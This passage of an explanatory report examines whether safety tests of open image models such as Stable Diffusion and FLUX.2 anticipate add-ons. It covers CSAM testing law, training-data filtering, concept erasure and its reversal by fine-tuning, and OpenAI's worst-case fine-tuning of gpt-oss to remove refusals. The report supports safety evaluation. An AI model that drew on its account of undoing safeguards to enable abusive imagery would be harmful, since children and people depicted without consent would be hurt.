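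The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. Regulations can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable with a fine. The government planned an expert group to work out how testers should protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after their staff, according to PublicTechnology.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but the minister must still make regulations under it, and Parliament must approve them in draft. Until those regulations are in force, a British developer that tests directly for CSAM remains in much the same legal position as before the Act.

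The Act also creates an offence aimed at harmful add-ons. It will be illegal to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the images were already illegal, but the fine-tuned models that produced them were not. The Internet Watch Foundation had found one webpage with links to models made to depict 128 different victims.

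The government says this offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence was still not in force in August 2026. Once it is, a researcher who downloads such a model to study it could be committing an offence unless a defence applies. The Act therefore includes this offence among those the testing scheme can cover.

The scheme permits tests but does not require them, so a developer could still choose not to find out what its model can do. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the scheme but argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

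### Which gaps could developers have foreseen?

The law explains only part of what the evaluations missed, because testers can legally measure control over pose with pictures of chairs or fully dressed people, and likeness with photographs of adults who agreed to take part. The table compares the three evaluations on four gaps that matter for add-ons.

| Gap | Stable Diffusion (2022) | HEIM (2023) | FLUX.2 (2025–26) |
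|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the weights | No test | Some derivative models | No test |
| Combinations of add-ons | No test | No test | No test |
| Cost of modifying the model | No test | No test | No test |
| Likeness of private people | Listed as misuse, no test | No test | Partly tested, with uploaded pictures |

Stable Diffusion's developers had good reason to expect others to retrain the model's weights, because they had done so themselves. CompVis made version 1.2 by training version 1.1 further, and versions 1.3 and 1.4 by training 1.2 further. The developers compared the results each time, so they knew that more training could change what the model drew. They could not have known which derivative models people would make, but they could have fine-tuned the model on a few small collections of harmless pictures and recorded how quickly it changed. By the time of FLUX.2, there were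 thousands of derivative models to learn from.

Testing the base model alone could make the risk of generating likenesses of private people look small. Stable Diffusion had no word that would produce an unknown person's face, and it often drew faces badly. A tester who typed in the names of 100 private individuals would have found almost no likeness and might have concluded that the risk was small. Textual Inversion had shown a way round this three weeks before the release, but Gal and colleagues did not think it preserved identity well enough to be a concern. A developer in August 2022 could therefore reasonably have expected the problem to come later. By the end of that year, DreamBooth had made it much more urgent.

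Cinder's tests partly closed this gap because FLUX.2 accepts reference pictures without an add-on. Testers could upload a photograph and check whether the person was still identifiable in a prohibited picture. The published results include no separate score for likeness and do not cover a LoRA trained on many photographs of one person. Such a LoRA could produce a better likeness, and training it might also weaken the safeguards.

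In August 2022, nobody could have tested Stable Diffusion with ControlNet or IP-Adapter, because neither existed. A developer could have guessed that people would combine add-ons, but not which ones. This excuse for not testing combinations was already weak for HEIM, since Zhang and colleagues had shown ControlNet working with community models in early 2023. It does not apply to FLUX.2, because by then people had built ControlNets, face adapters and LoRAs for several model families, and similar add-ons for FLUX.2 were almost certain to follow.

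One practical problem is that the developer of a model with a new architecture has to train its own add-ons before release. This need not take much compute compared with training the base model. CompVis reports that Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on A100 processors. The edge, depth, pose, region and surface ControlNets that Zhang and colleagues later trained for Stable Diffusion models took 1,700 hours in total, or about 1 per cent of that. Add-ons for a model as large as FLUX.2 [dev] would take more compute, but a developer could start with one pose adapter and a few LoRAs trained on images of volunteers.

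**Cost of modifying the model.** For Stable Diffusion this hardly mattered where explicit pictures were concerned, because the safety checker was separate and users could switch it off. It matters far more for FLUX.2, whose main protection is supposed to be in the weights. Let $v(b)$ be the share of test prompts that produce a violation after someone has spent a budget $b$ on changing the model, measured for example in hours of computing. An evaluator who regards a violation rate of $\tau$ as serious then wants to know

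$$C(\tau) = \min\{\,b : v(b)\ge \tau\,\}$$

which is the smallest budget that brings violations up to that level. Cinder measured $v(0)$, the rate before anyone changes the model. Suppose one model starts at 1 per cent and its rival at 10 per cent, but an hour of fine-tuning brings both to 40 per cent. (These numbers are invented too.) The tenfold advantage then disappears for anyone willing to spend an hour. If the safer model instead needs a thousand hours to reach 40 per cent, most people will never get there.

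Black Forest Labs foresaw this gap, since it named fine-tuning and LoRAs in its list of limitations. A developer can begin to fill the gap without making illegal pictures. The developer can use the same filtering and safety training to remove something harmless, such as a kind of animal, from a test version of the model, then measure how much data and computing it takes to put the animal back. The result may differ for sexual content, so this test gives only an estimate.

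## Do safeguards in the weights survive later training?

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out a separate filter on prompts or images. Safeguards in the weights are harder to avoid because they limit what the model can generate. Developers create them by filtering the training data or by training the model to suppress particular content, and Black Forest Labs did both for FLUX.2.

Filtering means deleting pictures before training so the model never learns what they show. Deleting only the prohibited pictures is often not enough, because image models can combine things they have seen separately. Stable Diffusion could draw an astronaut riding a horse, which few photographs show. Similarly, a model that has learned from pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any.

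The non-profit groups Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies that have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. Leaving out either kind of image should prevent a model from combining the two, unless someone adds the missing kind later. If the model's weights are open, anyone can try to do that by fine-tuning.

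### Stable Diffusion 2's filter

Stability AI removed adult pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 before releasing the model in November 2022, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. It used a filter made by LAION that estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists a strict threshold of 0.1, which also excludes pictures that are probably harmless.

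Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave the reason for the filter in a message to users: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means pornography and nudity.) When some users called this censorship, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on such content themselves, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Stability AI evidently did not expect the filter to stop people willing to train the model further.

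Stability AI soon loosened the filter. It released version 2.1 in December 2022 with "less restrictive dataset filtering", according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Microsoft's copy of the model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, shows that Stability AI made this version by training version 2 further, with the filter's threshold raised to 0.98 for the last 155,000 steps. At that level, the filter excludes only pictures that it rates as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI could therefore reverse much of its filtering without training a new model from scratch.

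Stable Diffusion 2 is weak evidence of how well filtering works, because other things changed at the same time. For example, users found that they could no longer imitate certain artists by name, but Mostaque attributed this to the way the new version encoded text, according to Fortune (2022). Researchers later found that Stable Diffusion 2 models could still generate sexually explicit pictures. To measure a filter's effect, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in the filter.

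### Training with and without pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues trained such pairs of models. They first tested more than 20 ways to find pictures of children, including keyword searches of captions, age estimation from faces, and models that answer questions about a picture. They checked the results against hand-labelled pictures. Paintings of children and pictures showing only part of a child's body also counted as pictures of children.

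The best method, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9 per cent of the pictures of children. The best method using only pictures found 87.9 per cent, and the best using only captions found 58.8 per cent. The combined method also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children, so a developer who used it would lose a lot of harmless training data.

Missing 6.1 per cent may sound like a small error. But one of the training collections, CC3M, had 2,267,817 pictures. About 41.9 per cent showed people, and 16.9 per cent of those showed children. The number of pictures of children left after filtering was therefore about

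$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times 0.061 \approx 9{,}800$$

In the larger LAION-Face collection of 34.3 million pictures, the same method found a smaller share and missed about 519,000. In the collections of billions of pictures that developers often use, it would miss millions.

Creţu and colleagues then trained models with Stable Diffusion 1's architecture on the full and filtered versions of both collections. The two models in each pair had the same settings, starting weights and data order. Testing the models on CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they used "child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in. The filter removes children but leaves glasses, just as a real filter might remove children but leave adult sexual content. A picture counted as a success if the human rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses.

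Filtering made success less likely but did not prevent it. The filtered model trained on CC3M needed 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and the one trained on LAION-Face needed nine. Automatically improving the prompts reduced these numbers to nine and seven. Filtering also raised the average age the children appeared to be from between 7 and 8 to about 15.

After brief fine-tuning on pictures of children, most of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models disappeared. The filtered LAION-Face model then needed the same number of attempts as the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more. The children generated by the filtered models still looked two to four years older on average than those from the unfiltered models. In a smaller test with five raters from the team, filtering made no significant difference to models personalised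 to depict a particular child.

### Would a perfect filter hold?

These failures could have come from the pictures that the detector missed. To rule this out, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The training data therefore contained no pictures of the character, just as if a perfect filter had removed them.

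Prompts alone never produced Sprigatito, even with 20 different written descriptions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts to generate Sprigatito wearing glasses succeeded. The name contains *gatito*, Spanish for "small cat", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled. After some additional training, 85 of 100 attempts succeeded.

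Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives closed models little protection and open models none. The Sprigatito test is good evidence that even a perfect filter can fail, since one clear failure is enough to show that. It is weaker evidence of how easily such a filter would fail for other content, because Sprigatito resembles a cat, which the model could already draw, and glasses are simple to add. Only one of the researchers judged these pictures.

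The main experiment has similar limits. CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and the researchers could not check whether models learn the two equally easily. Their models were also small and trained on millions of pictures instead of billions. They expect filters to do worse on larger collections, because more pictures of children would remain and the models would be better at combining what they had learned. The drop from 12 attempts on CC3M to nine on LAION-Face fits this expectation, but LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, so size may not be the only reason.

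Filtering also had side effects. On LAION-Face, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds with a visible face show children. Its pictures of women also looked more like paintings. With both collections, the prompt "mother" produced older women. An overall quality score showed few significant changes, so a developer relying on it could easily have missed these problems. Filters with fewer false alarms removed some of the side effects on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M.

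### Measuring protection in time

No one can test every prompt and every form of training. Creţu and colleagues therefore ask whether a given approach would take a person unreasonably long. A safeguard passes if

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time to adapt the model (zero for someone who only writes prompts), $t_2$ is the time to make and check one picture, and $Q_\alpha$ is the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability $\alpha$. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, for example 20 years.

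If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the number needed is the smallest whole number $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 95 per cent, a user with a success rate of 25 per cent needs 11 attempts, which give a 95.8 per cent chance of at least one success, since ten give only 94.4 per cent. With a success rate of 50 per cent, the user needs five attempts, which give a 96.9 per cent chance, since four give only 93.8 per cent. Halving the success rate from 50 to 25 per cent therefore means a user needs only six more attempts. The table adds two much lower rates and assumes that each attempt takes ten seconds.

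| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 25% | 11 | about 2 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | about 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3.5 days |

Since the filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts, it must have succeeded between 22 and 24 per cent of the time. A filter would have to reduce that rate much further before the number of attempts became a serious obstacle on a home computer.

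For an open model, the adaptation time $t_1$ matters more. If fine-tuning restores a high success rate, a person can avoid the thousands of failed attempts in the last row. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that adapting an open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. With existing methods, adaptation usually takes less than an hour.

The formula describes one person working alone, but people share derivative models. Once someone has adapted a model and uploaded it, $t_1$ for everyone else is the time it takes to find and download the file. Moderation on sharing sites can make finding it take longer. The formula also leaves out the skill required and the risk of getting caught.

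### The case for partial protection

A safeguard that fails against a determined person may still deter others. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a few prompts, since fine-tuning takes more planning. Filtering can also reduce the number of harmful pictures people produce with the unmodified model. Creţu and colleagues doubt that small obstacles deter people who seek CSAM, since these people already break the law and may not be in a hurry. The argument for deterrence is more convincing for casual abuse, but none of these experiments measured how many people would give up.

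Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found in *No Safe Dose* that filtering training data can keep part of its effect after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the same model on different collections of about 8 million pictures, of which 0 to 9.6 per cent were unsafe. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including sexual content, violence and weapons, but they did not test for CSAM or NCII. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each trained model, nine-tenths of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe results.

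The model trained without pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe results for 16.6 per cent of the prompts, compared with 26.4 per cent for the model with the most unsafe training data. Friedrich and colleagues tried a stricter filter that removed every picture flagged by any of four classifiers, but the rate fell only to 13.6 per cent. They suggest that the model can combine safe parts into unsafe pictures, which is also why removing only CSAM from the training data is not enough. Filtering reduced sexual content and nudity the most, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the amount of unsafe data.

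Fine-tuning both models on attractive, safe pictures made them less safe. The filtered model's rate of unsafe output rose to 25.3 per cent, almost as high as the other model's original rate. The other model's rate also rose, leaving a gap of 6.9 percentage points, down from 9.8. The remaining gap supports the case that filtering gives partial protection during ordinary use, but the fine-tuning was not an attempt to restore unsafe content, and someone trying to do that would choose different pictures.

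Results from language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered text withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens meant to undo the protection. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. The contrast with Sprigatito may arise because a character is a single visual pattern, much like animals the model can already draw, whereas a body of written knowledge contains many separate facts. The two experiments also used different models and measures, so the tenfold figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for image models.

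Even partial protection has to justify any loss in quality. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss, but they had to remove only 1.2 per cent of the original collection. In *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026), restricted categories such as weapons, copyrighted characters and children covered about 38 per cent of the pictures. Removing them all reduced a score for following detailed prompts from 84.21 to 79.30 and cut the rate at which the model drew restricted content on request from 29.06 to 0.11 per cent.

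Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose a compromise that lets the model learn from restricted pictures but keeps the unwanted knowledge in a removable part of the network. They split each caption in two. For a picture of a dark rifle on sand, the removable part receives "an assault rifle" and another part receives "a dark object resting on sand". The removable part learns mainly about rifles, and the other about colour, light and setting. After the developer takes out the removable part, the resulting model scored 82.31 and drew restricted content in 1.63 per cent of cases.

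A developer releasing the model openly would have to leave the removable part out of the published files, because reattaching it restores the content. The main experiments tested prompts designed to get around the safeguard, but not further training, so it is unclear whether the missing knowledge would be any harder to put back than with ordinary filtering.

### Erasing a concept after training

Developers have to filter data before training, which is a problem if they discover unwanted content in a finished model. Concept erasure instead changes the trained weights so that the model stops drawing a particular object, style or kind of content. This takes much less computation than training again, but the model has already learned the concept, and the change may only make it harder to generate.

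*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion models relearned erased concepts after fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures. A hobbyist who personalised such a model for a harmless purpose could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident.

Later tests supported this. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) examined two prominent methods and found that erased concepts could return in high quality after light fine-tuning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites another study in which fine-tuning brought back erased content for every method tested, which suggests that the methods share a weakness.

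Some newer erasure methods withstand later training better. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated subject. The measured rate at which guns came back rose from 2 to 24 per cent with one older method, and from 0 to 6 per cent with their own. They had found that ordinary fine-tuning leaves some parts of the attention layers almost unchanged, so their method avoids changing those parts.

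The improvement also held for two kinds of fine-tuning that Li and colleagues had not used when designing the method, so the method is more likely to help with add-ons that don't exist yet. But they acknowledge that neither their method nor similar ones can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately teaches the model the erased concept again, so the 6 per cent figure applies only to accidental recovery.

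### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Model immunisation is meant to hinder deliberate harmful fine-tuning. Before release, the developer simulates this training and adjusts the weights so that it works badly, while trying to keep the model able to learn harmless things. If this worked reliably, it would increase $t_1$ for abuse without taking away the LoRAs and other add-ons that most users want.

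A developer who immunises a model cannot assume that resistance measured before release will last once other people have the weights. *GIFT* (2025) reports better resistance than two earlier methods for objects, art styles and sexual content, with the model still able to draw safe subjects. But in a broader test of four immunisation methods, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection weakened substantially and sometimes disappeared.

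## Can the gain from add-ons be estimated before release?

Developers who cannot stop people from extending a model can still try to estimate before release how much the extensions will add. Stable Diffusion's history gives some idea of how well this could have worked. The table shows when researchers published seven add-ons and what earlier work they could already build on when Stability AI released the model on 22 August 2022.

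| Add-on | Published | Time after release | Already available in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 2021 | Before release | The method, tested on language models |
| Textual Inversion | Early August 2022 | Before release | The method, tested on an earlier image model |
| DreamBooth | August 2022 | Same month | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| InstructPix2Pix | November 2022 | 3 months | Prompt-to-Prompt and GPT-3 |
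| ControlNet | February 2023 | 6 months | Detectors for edges, depth and pose |
| IP-Adapter | August 2023 | 12 months | CLIP's image encoder |
| InstantID | January 2024 | 17 months | Face-recognition networks |

Textual Inversion was the easiest add-on to foresee. Gal and colleagues had tested it on Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion model, then the largest publicly available text-to-image model. They wrote that the method did not rely on details of that model's design and expected it to be "easily applicable" to larger models. Rombach had also worked on Stable Diffusion, so its developers were well placed to try the method on their own weights before release.

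DreamBooth was only partly foreseeable. People could have guessed that users would fine-tune the model on their own photographs, but earlier experience suggested that a handful would not be enough. Ruiz and colleagues note that older image generators could overfit when trained on so few pictures, and that one method for faces needed about 100. They call it a "peculiar finding" that large diffusion models, with careful settings, could learn a new subject from three to five pictures.

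For the later add-ons, the demand was easier to foresee than the method. CompVis had listed faces and the arrangement of objects among the model's weaknesses, DALL-E 2 already offered some editing, and Stability AI promised animation in its release notice. A developer could therefore have named layout control, likeness and editing as likely goals, but could not have predicted how much computing or effort they would take. Nobody knew in August 2022 that a pose adapter would take 300 GPU hours, or that a single download would let users depict almost anyone from one photograph. These requirements matter because they determine how many people can make or use an add-on.

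### How soon did the same add-ons reach later models?

Once a method was public, people transferred it to new models much faster. Black Forest Labs (2024) released FLUX.1 on 1 August 2024. InstantX and Shakker Labs published an early ControlNet for it on 14 August and a further-trained version on 26 August, according to *FLUX.1-dev-Controlnet-Union* (2024). XLabs AI's IP-Adapter appeared on 21 August, according to *Flux Controlnet Union Pro release* (2024), a log of new tools for FLUX. The wait for a ControlNet fell from six months to 13 days, and the wait for an IP-Adapter from 12 months to 20 days. Most of the original wait was evidently spent inventing the methods.

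LoRAs also came quickly. According to the same log, people had trained some on company logos and handwriting by 25 August. XLabs AI's *x flux* provides a finished LoRA, an edge ControlNet, and training scripts so other people can make their own.

These first versions were often poor. InstantX and Shakker Labs warned that their second release might not have been trained enough, and according to the log, users found the IP-Adapter "not quite there". An evaluator who tried only the add-ons available in the first month would have underestimated what users could do later.

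InstantX's *Qwen Image ControlNet Union* gives Qwen-Image edge, soft-edge, depth and pose control in one add-on. InstantX had 10 million pictures but trained for only 50,000 steps of 64 pictures each, or 3.2 million in all, so training used less than a third of the collection. It is unclear how soon after the base model this add-on was released. In September 2025, a month after first releasing Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen built similar controls into it.

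FLUX.2 could edit pictures and use reference images when it was released in November 2025, so users did not have to wait for add-ons to provide those functions. A separate ControlNet was in use by July 2026 at the latest. For FLUX 3 Image Klein, Black Forest Labs reported that two outside tools supported LoRA training "from day one".

Only two of the seven methods in the table were clearly available to test when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, but all seven were public by the time Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. A developer in 2024 could therefore have planned tests for all seven, though those tests would not have covered methods invented later.

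### Measuring an add-on in training compute

A developer who knows that an add-on is coming still needs to know how much it will improve the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring such improvements by the computing power used in training, or compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is

$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

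where $C$ is the compute used to train the model and $C'$ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helps as much as training with five times the compute.

One example is Toolformer, a language model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, while the fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the model's original training. Fine-tuning brought no significant gain on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

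Sometimes no larger model has a matching score, and Davidson and colleagues then estimate one. For example, a better way of checking solutions raised a mathematics score by 8 points, while a model trained with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. The team ran no experiments of its own and has little confidence in any single estimate. The researchers who invented an enhancement may also have chosen tests that made it look good. The estimated gain on one mathematics test was 1.2 million, which is hard to believe.

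These figures do not transfer directly to images, because they all come from language models. Many of the enhancements, such as reasoning step by step or browsing the web, have no close equivalent among Stable Diffusion's add-ons. A more basic problem is that $C'$ may not exist. Stable Diffusion has no input for a pose skeleton, and more training on captioned pictures would not create one. Such training also would not teach the model what a particular dog looks like if none of the pictures show that dog. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not meaningful when a model cannot do the task at all without the enhancement.

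The finding about computing time applies better to image models. The pose ControlNet took 0.2 per cent of the processor time used to train Stable Diffusion, the fine-tuning for InstructPix2Pix took 0.14 per cent, and personalising the model with DreamBooth took less than a millionth.

Developers could still use compute-equivalent gain for tasks that base models can already do to some extent, such as drawing legible text. They would need several models of the same design trained with different amounts of compute. Testing only the smallest would save money but might understate the gain, because Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements.

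### How much of the gap does an add-on close?

Likeness needs a different measure. One option is to divide the improvement by the distance to a sensible ceiling:

$$G = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

In the tests by Ruiz and colleagues, the DINO likeness scores on Stable Diffusion were 0.569 for Textual Inversion and 0.668 for DreamBooth, compared with 0.774 for real photographs. Moving from Textual Inversion to DreamBooth therefore closed

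$$\frac{0.668 - 0.569}{0.774 - 0.569} = \frac{0.099}{0.205} \approx 48\%$$

of the gap to real photographs. This was a visible improvement. Ruiz and colleagues concluded from their user study that a difference of around 0.1 in this score matters to people.

The result depends heavily on which score is used. Measured by CLIP-I, the other likeness score, DreamBooth closed only 22 per cent of the gap. An evaluator should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, or report both scores.

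The 48 per cent also compares two add-ons, so it does not measure the gain over the base model. Ruiz and colleagues reported that even a long description of a yellow alarm clock did not get Imagen to reproduce it, but they gave no likeness score for prompting alone. If Stable Diffusion had scored a hypothetical 0.40 from descriptions alone, Textual Inversion would have closed 45 per cent of the gap between the base model and real photographs, and DreamBooth 72 per cent.

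The test also included no people, for whom the result can be very different. In the later ratings by Peng and colleagues, DreamBooth closed 28 per cent of the gap to the top score of 1 when the subjects were animals, but widened the gap by 25 per cent when they were people.

An average likeness score also leaves out how people use a model. Someone who makes 20 pictures and keeps the best one cares more about that picture than about the average. The score does not measure effort either. DreamBooth cut training time from hours to minutes, and the shorter wait could have brought in more users even if the likeness had been no better.

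### Testing with known add-ons

The most direct way to estimate the gain from add-ons is to build a standard set of them for the new model before release and score the model with and without each one. The set could include a pose adapter, a face adapter and LoRAs trained on images of volunteers.

LoRAs take little compute to test. According to Black Forest Labs' *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?*, training one takes roughly one to three hours on a consumer graphics card, and a card with 12 gigabytes of memory is enough for the 4-billion-parameter version. Training one LoRA for each of 20 volunteers would therefore take 20 to 60 hours on one card. Control adapters take more compute, as the ControlNets for Stable Diffusion did.

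Developers of recent models could estimate this gain with software they already support. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* recommends the model for LoRA training, and the company had training tools ready when it released FLUX 3 Image Klein. The release notice for FLUX 3 Image Klein, reproduced in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), reports that the company and Cinder tested the model's checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, for abuse, but it mentions no tests of fine-tuned versions.

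Testing a model with a standard set of add-ons misses techniques that nobody has invented yet. In August 2022, the set could have included Textual Inversion, which would have shown that users could add new subjects, but it could not have included ControlNet, which came later. An evaluator's add-ons may also be worse than those that thousands of users eventually make, as the first adapters for FLUX.1 suggest. The measured gain is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

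### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer can ask its own experts to make the model as dangerous as they can, instead of copying known add-ons. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous risk assessment should cover the changes a malicious person could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

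*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They also trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve hacking exercises.

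Testing only the released weights can be misleading, as the biology results show. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. Fine-tuning made little difference on hacking tasks, which the original model had not refused. It failed those mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

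The fine-tuned model still did worse on average than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology it was, at most, slightly better than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This approach takes a lot of computing, specialist data and skilled staff, and it can still miss things. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also did not try to restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A more inventive attacker might therefore get more out of the model. They did not fine-tune the rival open models either, so gpt-oss's lead over them may be smaller than it looks.

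Before releasing an image model, experts could try to produce the best possible likeness of a volunteer, or restore a harmless concept that the developer had removed. A team that tried this in August 2022 might well have found something like DreamBooth, which is fine-tuning with carefully chosen captions. It would have been less likely to find ControlNet, which needed a new kind of input and a new component to process it. Experts who only retrain the existing weights can easily miss additions like these.

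### Leaving a margin for unknown methods

A safety margin is meant to allow for what the tests miss. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating a measured ability as a lower bound and taking precautions before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. If $\tau$ is that level, $S$ is the measured score and $m$ is the margin, the developer takes precautions when

$$S + m \ge \tau$$

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic counted a task as passed even if a model succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts, and treated its threshold as reached when the model passed at least half of the tasks.

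Adding a margin for future methods takes no computing, but too large a margin leads developers to restrict or withhold harmless models. Past add-ons give some idea of the right size. Suppose a developer had measured a likeness score of 0.569 with Textual Inversion in August 2022 and added a margin of 0.05. DreamBooth's score of 0.668 would have exceeded the total. A margin of 0.10 would have covered it, but only by 0.001.

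Choosing a margin for several add-ons at once is harder. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further enhancement for the same task adds less, but they found too few studies to say how much less. Multiplying the separate gains would probably make the margin too large.

They also suggest that a smaller margin may be enough when a developer can watch how people use a model and block risky enhancements. Developers can do this with hosted services but not with open weights, so the margin for an open model has to cover methods that people may invent years later.

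Even a generous margin covers only the ability that the test measures. A margin on a likeness score, for example, would not have covered pose control. When a new kind of add-on appears, the developer can measure its effect and include it in the standard set for the next model, but people will already have the current model's weights.

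## How should a release decision count expected add-ons?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can compare two futures. In one, people have the new model and the add-ons they are likely to build for it. In the other, they have only the existing models and the add-ons for those. Let $B_1$ and $H_1$ be the expected benefit and harm with the release, and $B_0$ and $H_0$ the same without it. The release is worth making if

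$$B_1 - B_0 > \lambda\,(H_1 - H_0)$$

The difference $H_1 - H_0$ is the marginal risk. The number $\lambda$ is the benefit needed to justify one more unit of harm. It is a moral judgement, so we can't determine it by experiment.

People keep using copies of old models after a new one appears, so a release decision should count the old models whether or not the new one is released, and it should count every model with its add-ons. If a developer compares a new model without add-ons to old models that have years of LoRAs and ControlNets, the new one will look too safe. Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing a new model plus add-ons with Stable Diffusion as it was in August 2022.

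### Two invented releases

Suppose that 10,000 people a year use existing open models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and that other users save a million hours of work. The table compares this baseline with two possible releases, counting the add-ons for each. All the numbers are invented.

| Each year | Existing models only | Plus a model that matches them | Plus a better, cheaper model |
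|---|---|---|---|
| People making abusive pictures | 10,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 |
| Abusive pictures per person | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Abusive pictures in total | 100,000 | 101,000 | 300,000 |
| Hours of work saved | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,600,000 |

If 6,000 of the original abusers switch to the matching model and 100 newcomers join them, they will make 61,000 abusive pictures with it. Those who switched would have made 60,000 of these pictures anyway, so the marginal risk is 1,000 pictures.

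The better model adds 200,000 abusive pictures and saves 600,000 more hours, or three hours for each extra picture. The matching model saves ten hours for each extra picture. Someone who requires at least five hours per picture would accept the matching model and reject the better one, even though the better one brings 60 times as much additional benefit. Many people would refuse to trade abusive pictures for saved hours at any rate, especially if the pictures were CSAM. But a developer who expects some abuse and releases the model anyway has implicitly accepted a rate.

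A release decision should give the cost of running a model as much weight as its quality. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, but running it locally takes at least $200,000 of graphics processors. A small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model runs on a personal computer. Easy interfaces also widen access, including for malicious people with few technical skills. An image model whose images are no better than its rivals' can therefore still add risk if it needs less memory or comes with simpler tools.

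Add-ons that don't exist yet enter the calculation as probabilities. Suppose the better model would add only 1,000 abusive pictures a year with today's add-ons, but 200,000 if someone published an especially easy likeness tool for it. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the expected addition is

$$0.8 \times 1{,}000 + 0.2 \times 200{,}000 = 40{,}800$$

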